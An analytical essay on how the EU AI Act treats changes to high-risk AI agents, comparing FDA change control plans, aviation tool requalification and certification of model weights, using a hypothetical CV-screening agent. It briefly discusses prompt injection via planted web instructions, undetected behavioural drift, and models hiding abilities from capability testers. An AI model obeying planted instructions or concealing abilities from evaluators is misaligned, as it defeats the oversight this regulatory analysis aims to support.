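The EU's AI Act sets a single threshold for changes to high-risk AI systems, whereas vehicle authorities can respond to a changed car in several ways, from reissuing a page of the file to demanding a new approval. If a change counts as a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system. It then needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets EU legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

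The screening agent is a high-risk system, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The Act does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents under EU Law* that it regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, and has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them. For EU law, an agent is therefore the whole system, including its scaffold, tools and permissions, so changing these can make the system new even if the model's weights stay the same.

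Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name is the provider, and a customer that uses the system is the deployer. Among high-risk systems that are not part of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The screening agent's vendor would therefore carry out its own assessment and issue a declaration, not a certificate. It would also be the first to judge whether a later change was substantial.

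### The definition in Article 3(23)

A substantial modification has three elements:

- The AI system changes after it goes on the market or into use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider specifies the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, and so has some influence over whether a changed system is treated as new. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice, because a broad assessment leaves fewer later changes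 outside it. A provider can also plan for particular changes in advance, so that the system is not treated as new when they are made.

The word "affects" leaves the most room for argument. If an agent still meets every requirement after an unplanned change, the vendor could argue that the change did not affect compliance. But if only changes that broke compliance counted, the law would require new assessments only for systems certain to fail them. Recital 128, in the Act's non-binding preamble, supports a much wider reading. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, and almost every update to an agent would meet that description.

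Under the most sensible reading, which falls between these two, a change affects compliance if the evidence from the initial assessment no longer shows that the system complies. This is close to the question in UN R156 of whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

If a change is substantial, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system simply stays with its current user.

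### The Blue Guide

The AI Act borrowed the idea of a substantial modification from general EU product law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022) is a handbook on that law, which authorities rely on heavily although it does not bind them. As Schnurr explains, it treats a modified product as new if three conditions hold together:

- The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
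- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The AI Act's test is broader because it doesn't require a new hazard or a higher risk. Replacing an agent's model with a less biased one would reduce a risk, but the change could still be substantial because the old bias tests would no longer describe the agent. The AI Act also omits the condition about making the product available. Nannini and colleagues find it unclear whether an agent that changes while in use has become "available" again. Article 43(4) removes that doubt for high-risk systems.

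Under the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer whose modified product needs a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. In practice, assessing an AI system that counts as new may therefore take no more work than extending a car's existing approval.

How much work this saves depends on whether the provider can show which test results a change does not affect. If a manufacturer fits new doors to a lift, engineers can explain why the old brake tests are still valid. The parts of an agent are harder to separate. Even an unchanged total score would not show that the old results still apply, because the agent may now fail at different tasks.

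The *Blue Guide* also lets manufacturers treat a software update as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance. For an AI agent, applying this rule depends on what "affect" means, which is disputed.

### When the customer becomes the provider

A substantial modification can also change who is responsible for the system. Under Article 25(1)(b), a customer, distributor or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The new provider must carry out the conformity assessment and meet a provider's other obligations.

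*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended these rules in July 2026. The original provider stops being the provider of the modified system but must help the new provider. Where relevant, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it, although suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Under the 2026 amendments, companies that breach either set of duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

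These are some of the contracts the screening agent's vendor would need to take responsibility for the whole agent. But Article 25(4) doesn't expressly require a supplier to announce changes before making them. Schnurr finds that the Act largely doesn't address how companies should tell each other about modifications, and that it places no direct duty on a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified a system. If the CV parser starts to leave out short jobs (change F), the vendor can count on being told only if the contract requires it.

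The parser example also shows a flaw in Article 25's wording. The parser company is a third party whose change may well affect the agent's accuracy, so on a literal reading the company could become the provider of a recruitment system it has never seen. A court would probably avoid this result by holding the vendor responsible for the services it builds on, but the text doesn't clearly require that.

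### Web search, sign-off and a newer model

Suppose the high-risk rules had already applied in January, and the vendor had assessed the agent as it was then, without planning for later changes.

**Adding web search (B)** is probably a substantial modification. The agent still screens applications, so its purpose looks the same, unless the vendor's documents described an agent that sees only anonymised records. But the agent can now find out who the applicants are. It also reads text from outside websites, where an attacker could plant instructions. The January risk assessment and security tests covered neither danger.

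Reasons to think the changed agent would pass a new assessment don't show that the old assessment still covers it. The vendor's lawyer could offer two such reasons, both of which may be right: the Act doesn't forbid an agent to learn an applicant's name, and new filters keep out planted instructions.

**Removing the recruiter's sign-off (C)** is harder to classify because the recruiter's employer makes the change. If the change is substantial, the employer becomes the provider. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so removing the sign-off seems to affect compliance directly.

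If the vendor's January documents show that it offered automatic sending as an option and assessed it, the change would not count as a substantial modification. If the vendor's instructions required sign-off, the employer's lawyer could still argue that the employer misused the system without modifying it, because the vendor built an agent that people can oversee, the approval queue still exists, and the employer only failed to follow the instructions. On that argument, the employer would have breached its duties as a deployer but would not have become a provider.

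Schnurr counts changes to human oversight among those that can affect compliance, but leaves open whether a customer who uses the vendor's own configuration screen is modifying the system. The stronger argument is that the permission to send emails is part of the system, so an agent that can email applicants without approval differs from the one the vendor assessed. The employer would need new evidence about what happens when the agent's mistakes reach applicants, but would not have to repeat the test on 200 past applications, since the agent judges CVs as before. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions about people, whether or not the AI Act treats the changed system as new.

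**Replacing Larch 4.1 with Larch 4.2 (D)** leaves the agent's purpose and permissions alone but changes the part that determines how it judges a CV. Schnurr discusses a nearly identical case, in which a vendor moves a recruitment system to a newer model and its accuracy changes significantly. He says whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update. Recital 128 supports treating an unplanned swap as substantial, because if a new operating system can count as a substantial modification, a new model should too.

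The vendor's best reply is to retest the agent. If the new version passes a non-inferiority test and the bias checks, the vendor can call the swap maintenance. By then it has done much of what a new assessment requires, so the legal label makes little practical difference while vendors assess themselves. If an outside certifier did the assessments, the label would determine whether anyone independent had to review the results.

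### Schnurr's four layers of change

Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples that would make such cases more predictable. He sorts changes into four layers, and all six changes to the screening agent fit somewhere:

| Layer | Schnurr's examples | Changes to the screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, distillation, new types of data | Newer Larch model (D) |
| System | External tools, data sources, agent scaffolding, system prompts that unlock new capabilities | Web search (B), altered parser (F), perhaps the reworded prompt (A) |
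| Safeguards | Input and output filters, guardrails, safety thresholds | Higher step limit (E), if the limit was there for safety |
| Organisation | Human oversight, responsibility for monitoring, transfers of control | No sign-off (C) |

This is useful because it includes changes that a vendor might not think of as changes to an AI system. But the layer alone doesn't determine whether a change is substantial. The reworded prompt and web search are both system changes, but the prompt shortens the explanations, while web search lets the agent identify applicants. Schnurr therefore adds criteria, such as whether a new function brings new or higher risks and whether the change significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. Vendors would need a numerical threshold for "significantly" before they could apply it to test results.

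Schnurr also recommends keeping routine updates outside the definition, so that vendors aren't afraid to improve their products. His paper is part of a series from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE says that Schnurr alone is responsible for the content. The recommendation is sensible, but it would suit those companies, and it could allow many small changes to add up to a large one. The definition refers to "a change", so a vendor can judge each update separately. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become substantial as a whole, though he notes that this would add to the compliance burden.

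His strongest example involves four AI systems in a hospital, each from a different vendor:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B uses that estimate when it advises on anaesthetic doses.
- System C monitors patients after surgery, and sets off alarms sooner for those whom A rated as high-risk.
- System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

A's vendor retrains it on data from newer patients, as planned, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores that B and C receive now have a different meaning from the ones their vendors tested them on. If A rates fewer elderly patients as high-risk, for example, C may raise the alarm too late for some of them, even though nobody has changed C.

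The example shows that separate assessments can miss a change in how the combined systems behave. The law still gives patients some protection. The vendors of B and C must keep monitoring their systems after sale, and C's vendor must correct C if it is no longer accurate enough, even if nobody made a substantial modification. But C's vendor may not know that A has changed, and may discover the problem only after C has missed several patients.

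### Agents that change without an update

An agent can also change while it is running. Nannini and colleagues do not count it as a substantial modification when an agent chooses from a documented list of tools, learns from its context within a session or retrieves documents, as long as the provider tested and documented this behaviour. If the agent updates its weights based on what happens in use, and the provider did not assess this in advance, they consider it a candidate for substantial modification.

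They find behavioural drift harder to classify. An agent might combine tools in ways the provider didn't expect, or accumulate memory across sessions that gradually alters how it works. Suppose the screening agent kept notes on each recommendation the recruiter overturned. After six months, the notes might lead it to reject most graduates of one university. Nobody would have edited the prompt, tools or weights, and there would be no particular day when the agent changed.

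The *Blue Guide* test fits drift badly because it needs a separate event, such as a software update, to compare with the original risk assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider that can't detect drift can't know whether its agent is still within the limits it assessed. A high-risk agent with "untraceable" drift therefore can't meet the Act's requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and monitoring, and can't lawfully go on the EU market. They recommend that providers regularly save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline.

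The argument is persuasive for an agent that accumulates memory without any record of it. It goes too far if "untraceable" includes every change that a provider might miss. Tests of an affordable size can miss fairly large differences, so a ban on agents with any undetected drift would keep nearly all agents off the market. A more workable rule would require the provider to rule out drift beyond a margin set in the initial assessment. The Act permits such a rule, since it allows systems to keep learning within limits that the provider has assessed.

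Some vendors can also avoid the problem by starting every run of the screening agent without notes from earlier runs. The agent's own history then can't change its behaviour, though a supplier's update still can.

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues called their conclusion the current legal position. This was premature because the high-risk requirements did not yet apply. The EU has since postponed them.

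### General-purpose assistants have no baseline

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on how the changed system compares with its initial conformity assessment. A general-purpose assistant, such as a chatbot that a company gives to all its staff, usually hasn't had this assessment because it isn't a high-risk system. Its later versions therefore can't be compared with an assessed purpose or assessed test results.

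Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system. Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose assistant to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes a provider even if it hasn't changed the assistant technically.

The law is less clear when HR staff who use the company's ordinary assistant to summarise CVs start asking it to compare candidates. Some staff may then rely on it as a recruitment system, although nobody decided to make it one. A strict rule could turn thousands of employers into providers because of how a few employees use a chatbot, while a lenient rule would let an employer rank applicants with a tool that nobody had assessed for recruitment.

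Agents make this harder because an assistant whose developer adds planning and tool use might start ranking applicants as one step in a broader task, although no one had deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to this because it assumes that a person chose the new purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may help because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, they extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That would bring more agents into the high-risk category, but an agent that nobody had yet assessed would still lack a baseline.

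### The compute threshold for modified models

The Commission uses a number for one kind of modification. Its guidelines of July 2025 cover companies that modify a general-purpose AI model, for instance by fine-tuning it. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, the guidelines use computing power:

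C_mod > C_orig / 3

C_mod is the computation used for the modification, and C_orig is the computation used to train the original model. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company would cross the threshold by using more than 10²⁵ operations to modify it. If the company can't find out C_orig, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

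Changing the scaffold, adding web search or extending the inference budget involves no training, so C_mod is zero however much the agent improves.

The gap lies between the rules for models and the rules for high-risk systems, rather than in the computing-power threshold. That threshold determines who must meet the obligations for a *model*, and computing power is much easier to count than capability. A scaffold change doesn't alter the model's weights, and their original developer remains responsible for them, with duties that an EU code of practice sets out in more detail. If a company gives a general-purpose assistant a far better scaffold but no high-risk purpose, it has neither made a new model nor substantially modified a high-risk system. Neither test requires anyone to reassess the assistant, even if it can now do much more.

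### One system or several?

The definition of a substantial modification compares a system with an earlier version of itself. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, points out that authorities also have to compare systems that exist at the same time. For example, the screening agent's vendor might sell it to 30 employers, each with its own prompt and tools. Whether these agents count as one system or 30 matters if one employer discovers that its agent unfairly rejects people with foreign degrees, because an authority then has to decide whether the other 29 need correcting too. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for deciding whether such agents are the same system when they are high-risk but not part of a regulated product.

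He proposes to treat two systems as the same if they have the same intended function, must meet the same requirements for working properly, and meet them to the same level. He would use the same criteria to decide whether an updated system is still the old one. He would combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into an overall level with a few broad steps, so a change in performance would call for a new assessment only if it moved the system from one step to another.

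The first two criteria would help because they require a provider to state what it is comparing. The combined level is a worse idea. Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one measure could be tolerable if the others remain high, so an agent's improved overall accuracy could partly offset growing bias against foreign graduates. Under the AI Act's separate requirements, doing well on one does not excuse failing another. The steps would work better if each requirement had its own set of them.

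Ferrario is more convincing when he says that providers can't realistically anticipate every permissible change to a high-risk system. The vendor can plan for newer versions of Larch, but probably not for every tool its customers will want in two years.

### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

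- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act lists separately, including recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products

The rules do not apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that starts selling a screening agent in 2027 could therefore keep selling it in 2028 without a conformity assessment.

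An agent that is updated often can easily lose this exemption. The preamble to the 2026 regulation refers in one sentence to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to "any significant change", a much looser condition. The original Act's preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is one that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee, and an exempt agent has never had an assessment. Its vendor would have to reconstruct what the agent was like in December 2027 to show that later updates had not changed it significantly.

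The exemption also makes Ferrario's question more pressing, because it covers further units of the same "type and model", which the regulation does not define. If the vendor sells the agent to a new customer in 2028 with a different prompt and an extra tool, it could reasonably argue that this is another unit of the old agent, while an authority could just as reasonably call it a new agent.

The Commission is supposed to resolve some of these uncertainties by writing guidelines on substantial modification, a duty set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among planned documents, and MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported the plan in December 2025. A year later, they do not seem to have appeared. The separate guidelines on which systems are high-risk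 have reached a public draft, open for comment until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Vendors of recruitment agents have just under a year before they must apply the definition of substantial modification themselves.

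## Can changes be approved before they are made?

Under the AI Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw or planned it in the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in far more detail how to plan such changes. The maker of a medical device normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains an AI device every few months would therefore have to apply repeatedly. A predetermined change control plan lists future changes and how the maker will test each one. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without applying again.

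FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. FDA's December 2024 version contains the same three parts, decision chart and kinds of worked example that Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The guidance is not binding, but a maker must follow its authorised plan. If it departs from the plan, the device is generally unlawful to sell, and FDA can seek to have it seized.

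### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. For the monitor, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly while sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. These changes can improve measured performance, allow new sources of input (such as another make of camera), or sometimes adapt the device to a particular group of patients. The description also specifies how often updates will come, whether they install automatically, and whether every hospital gets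 the same update. No change may take the device outside its intended use.

The **modification protocol** describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one, which should reveal a slow decline over many updates. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

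The one exception is that the maker may test again if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if a server crashed halfway through, but it also gives a maker with a disappointing result a reason to look for an unrelated cause.

In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and describes their combined effect. Suppose the monitor's manufacturer also plans to support a cheaper blood-pressure sensor. Retraining and the new sensor might each reduce sensitivity slightly, and the combined reduction might be too large.

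The FDA suggests a table that links each listed change to its methods for data, retraining, testing and release. A vague entry such as "general improvements" would be hard to include, because nobody could say which test it had to pass.

### When a change falls outside the plan

Before each update, the maker has to check whether the plan lists the change and whether the protocol was followed exactly. If both are true, the maker documents and releases the update. If the plan doesn't list the change, FDA's ordinary rules apply. If the plan lists it but the maker didn't follow the protocol, a new application is very likely needed, since plans contain only changes that would otherwise have required one.

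FDA's examples show how strict this is:

| Device | Change | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | No |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Uses a thermal camera | Yes |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Goes directly to patients | Yes |
| Ventilator software | Retrained for a group of patients named in the plan, and tested as planned | No |
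| Ventilator software | Retrained for the same group, but with a different reference standard for the right answer | Yes |

The ventilator's maker tested the last update with a different method from the one FDA had approved along with the change. The update may still have been as good as the one before it.

Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application. If another maker wants to show that its new device is equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare it with the version from before the planned changes. Each new version also needs a new device identifier, as Brown and Szewczyk note, whereas a car's RXSWIN can stay the same through many software updates.

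### How many devices have plans

Few device makers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), more than half of them in radiology. Much of the gap comes from its smaller device count, 168 for the year against an average of about 265 a year in the other study (794 over three years). But if 28 of the other study's 43 plans date from 2024, only 15 are left for 2023 and 2025 together, so the two studies probably also counted plans differently.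 In both studies, at least five in six devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say no one has yet identified the barriers. One likely barrier is that a maker has to know its next few changes, and how to test them, before the first version goes on sale.

Outsiders can't always see what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the plans they examined: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment, and a way of notifying users. Of these plans, 90% reported a list of modifications and 83% a protocol, but only 72% reported all four elements.

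Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under an authorised plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets as the original device for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The maker also had to show that the update was non-inferior to the previous version within patient subgroups.

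The fixed targets keep overall accuracy from declining over many updates, but small losses within a subgroup could still add up if later updates use the subgroup check in the same way.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act addresses planned changes in two passages. The definition in Article 3(23) depends only on whether the provider foresaw or planned the change. Article 43(4), which covers systems that keep learning after sale, is stricter and requires the provider to have determined the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Neither passage mentions a test protocol or a pass mark. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of the changes must be.

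This gives vendors a reason to describe their plans broadly. The screening agent's vendor could easily write in its first assessment that it "may update the underlying model and connect further tools to improve performance". On a loose reading, web search, Larch 4.2 and most other later changes to the agent would then count as foreseen.

In an example from Schnurr, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then starts using it for every job it advertises. If the vendor had assessed the system for the broader purpose of "ranking job applicants", the new use would not have counted as a change, even though the system might be much worse at ranking applicants for accounting jobs.

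An authority or court could limit this by deciding that a provider has foreseen a change only if it also assessed the risks. Schnurr already reads the rule on learning systems this way, with performance allowed to change only within the limits set in the risk assessment. He also points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a very similar definition. The test in that guidance is whether an update brings risks that were not anticipated in the original assessment, such as new ways to attack the product. By that standard, the words "further tools" would not cover web search unless the vendor had considered that a website might contain instructions planted for the agent.

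The work of designing tests could also limit how many changes a vendor includes in a plan. If every planned change needs its own test and pass mark, as FDA recommends, a vendor that lists 40 tools has to design tests for all 40.

An independent reviewer is probably the best safeguard against overbroad plans. If FDA and a maker can't agree on a plan, FDA can still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, so rejecting the plan doesn't have to keep a useful product off the market. The EU's self-assessed systems have no such reviewer, although a market surveillance authority could reject the vendor's reading afterwards.

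However, strict requirements can discourage vendors from submitting a plan. The FDA asks for specific changes with specific tests, and about 95% of AI devices in the larger study had no plan. If the Commission asked for the same detail, many vendors might go without one, and then either reassess every significant change or, more likely, argue that few of their changes were significant.

### Graded re-testing in aviation

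A plan covers only the changes that somebody anticipated. Aviation has a rule for unanticipated changes. Engineers use software tools to help certify aircraft software, for instance to check whether the tests have exercised every part of the code. If a tool is wrong, a fault in the aircraft's software may go unnoticed, so the tool itself has to be qualified under the DO-330 standard.

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, drawing on an account by Pothon and colleagues, describes how much work is needed when an applicant wants to use a qualified tool again:

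- **Nothing has changed.** The version, the operating environment, the requirements and the records are all identical, so the qualification carries over.
- **Only the environment has changed.** The qualification carries over if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
- **The tool has changed.** The applicant analyses the impact of the change, then renews the parts of the qualification that it affects.

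The need for requalification depends on whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and the certification goal it serves. A new colour scheme for the checking tool doesn't change what its verdicts mean, so the impact analysis should find little or nothing to renew. But if one altered line makes the tool count a half-tested instruction as tested, its verdicts no longer support the claim that the tests are complete, and it needs requalification however small the edit was.

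The applicant must also show that the old qualification still applies; otherwise, the qualification lapses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems with physical bodies, likewise holds that nobody can presume that evidence for one configuration is still valid after a material change.

This default suits agents well, but the analysis behind it is harder to apply to them. An engineer can often trace an edited line of an ordinary program to the outputs it affects, but nobody can read a reworded prompt and work out which of 200 applications will now get a different answer. Zietsman quotes a European aviation report on neural networks that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Asking the DO-330 question about an agent can identify which claims a change puts at risk, and so which tests to run again, but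 it will seldom establish that no test is needed.

### A draft plan for the screening agent

Suppose the certification body had approved a change plan together with the screening agent in January. It might look like this, with invented limits:

| Change | Allowed under the plan? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A: reworded prompt | Yes, if the job requirements and the choice between interview and rejection stay the same | Passes both tests |
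| E: higher step limit | Yes, up to 500 steps | Passes both tests in runs as long as the new limit allows |
| B: web search | Only on listed sites | The scaffold blocks all other sites; passes both tests with search switched on |
| C: emails without sign-off | No | New assessment |

Each test checks one of the two capability claims. In the agreement test, the certifier runs the January version and the new version on the same 630 past applications, which the vendor never sees. The new version passes if the results rule out a loss of more than 2.5 percentage points, the margin worked out earlier. In the identification test, a tester tries hard to make the agent name the applicants behind 300 anonymised records. The version fails if the tester succeeds even once.

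**The reworded prompt (A)** is the easiest case, but the vendor could abuse it by trying again and again. Suppose a new prompt really does cost 2.5 points. The agreement test will wrongly pass it about 2.5% of the time. If the vendor submits 20 equally bad prompts, each tested on fresh applications, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the test set is fixed, repeated attempts are less independent, but the vendor can learn from its failures what scores well on that set. The plan should therefore limit the vendor to perhaps three attempts per change, with every attempt recorded and only a pass or fail result reported back.

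**The higher step limit (E)** needs longer test runs. A run of 500 steps covers about 160 people, and an agent that judges the 10th applicant well may judge the 140th less carefully. The 630 applications fill only about four such runs. If errors cluster late in a run, four runs provide much less evidence than 630 separate cases would, and the certifier should add more runs.

Whether **web search (B)** can be approved in advance depends on which sites are on the list. A national database of qualifications could help the agent judge an unfamiliar degree and contains nothing about individuals. A company register names directors, so the agent could use it to identify an applicant who once ran a business, even though the register looks just as harmless. Sites where anyone can post should stay off the list, because an applicant could plant instructions there. The certifier can check the list, and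 that all other sites are blocked, without running the model.

**Removing the sign-off (C)** resembles giving the skin-lesion software directly to patients, because no professional sees the output first and neither test measures what happens without that review. The recruiter's employer would make this change, but the plan binds only the vendor. Either the vendor would have to lock the setting, or the certificate would have to lapse for any customer that changed it.

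The plan leaves out the move to Larch 4.2 (D) because in January the vendor can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that FDA's plans likewise do not permit "unrestricted model replacement". The altered CV parser (F) can't be in the plan either, unless the parser company agrees to give notice of its changes.

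Finally, changes that each pass the tests alone can fail when combined. Each new version should therefore be tested with all earlier changes in place and always compared with the agent approved in January.

### Abilities that the tests do not measure

The main objection to such a plan is that a changed agent may be able to do something the plan has no test for. In a second version of FDA's patient monitor example, the maker retrains the model as planned, and its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. But the maker notices that the model can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so FDA would require a new application.

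The FDA's answer is right, but it relies on the maker noticing the ability and wanting to advertise it. A maker that had not noticed the ability would have seen only unchanged scores.

The same could happen with the screening agent. With 500 steps, it processes ten times as many applicants in a run, so it might now recognise that two applications for different vacancies come from the same person and count the first rejection against the second application. Nobody planned this ability, and it could keep people from getting jobs. The agent would still pass the identification test because it has not named anybody, and it would also pass the agreement test if the 630 past applications contain few repeat applicants.

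Adding a test for repeat applicants would fix this example but not others like it. A better reply is that a plan doesn't have to predict every ability if it limits what the agent can do with them. An agent that can reach only a qualifications database, can email only applicants, and needs a recruiter's approval for every email has few ways to cause harm with an unexpected ability. These limits hold however capable the agent becomes, as long as the scaffold, not the prompt, enforces them. The best reason for excluding C from the plan is that the recruiter's sign-off protects applicants against whatever the tests miss.

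This protection is incomplete. A recruiter who sees 160 tidy rejections may approve them all without noticing that the repeat applicants did badly. The plan could require the certifier to read a sample of the agent's logs after each change and treat any behaviour that the January version did not show as outside the plan. Reading logs is slow and will miss some new behaviour, but it does not depend on the vendor wanting to advertise.

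A full reassessment after every change would also use a test set with blind spots. But it would let an outsider look afresh at the whole agent and ask a question that nobody thought of in January, which a plan does not. An expiry date, say after a year or ten changes, whichever came first, would restore that outside review at intervals.

This reply works well for the minimum claim, because an extra ability does not make the agent worse at agreeing with recruiters, and the agreement test would catch most side effects that did. It works less well for the claim that the agent can't identify applicants, because more steps and more information tend to bring out abilities that an earlier test missed. With both 500 steps and a search tool, the agent could look up every line of a CV and combine what it found. A cautious certifier might allow either E or B under the plan, but ask for a new assessment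 before the vendor used both.

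## Can certification attach to the model weights alone?

A change plan reduces the work of certifying updates, but a certifier still has to assess every agent separately, and hundreds of vendors might build agents on Larch 4.1. Assessing Larch itself once and letting all of those vendors rely on the result would take far less work.

Weights are convenient to certify. They are a set of files, so a developer can hash them and later show that they are the ones the certifier tested. They usually stay the same while vendors reword prompts and connect new tools. One assessment shared across products can also justify work that nobody would repeat for each one. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time horizon research, as Starace notes, and put less effort into the others.

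A customer who rents a model and sees only its name has a harder time identifying the weights. Starace could not pin Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to a dated version, so Google could have changed the weights without changing the name.

### The argument and its weak step

The argument for certifying weights is strongest for an upper-limit claim. Suppose the worry is that someone could use Larch 4.1 to break into company networks. With an invented figure, the argument runs:

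1. Every product built on Larch 4.1 uses the same weights.
2. Testers give those weights the best scaffold, tools and inference budget they can, and try hard to make the model break into test networks.
3. The model succeeds in 20% of attempts.
4. Nobody else will build a set-up that does better than the testers' own.
5. Therefore no product built on Larch 4.1 will succeed in more than 20% of attempts.

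Testers can establish everything here except that nobody will build a better set-up, which is a prediction about other people's future work.

Such predictions can be badly wrong. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. A certifier who relied on the lower score would have set a limit that the same weights could exceed by 29 percentage points.

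Testers are also outnumbered and may have a few weeks before a model's release, while everyone else has years afterwards. The best scaffold differs between models and tasks, so testers need a good one for each danger they want to rule out.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, includes requirements meant to make the prediction safer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them. Developers who sign must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", suited both to the people who might misuse the model and to its expected use. They can adapt the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget, or fine-tune the model. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, since the limit would be too low if the model hid an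 ability.

This should prevent careless testing. It can't make this year's best methods as good as those of two years from now.

### Safety margins

A certifier can accept that better scaffolds will come and leave room for them. Let T be the success rate at which a capability becomes unacceptable, u the best rate the testers achieved, and g an allowance for future elicitation. The weights pass if

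u + g ≤ T.

If T is 50% and u is 20%, the allowance can be at most 30 points. The 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take up almost all of it. That gap is between weak and strong elicitation, so careful testers should miss less than that. But nobody can measure how much they missed until someone builds a better scaffold.

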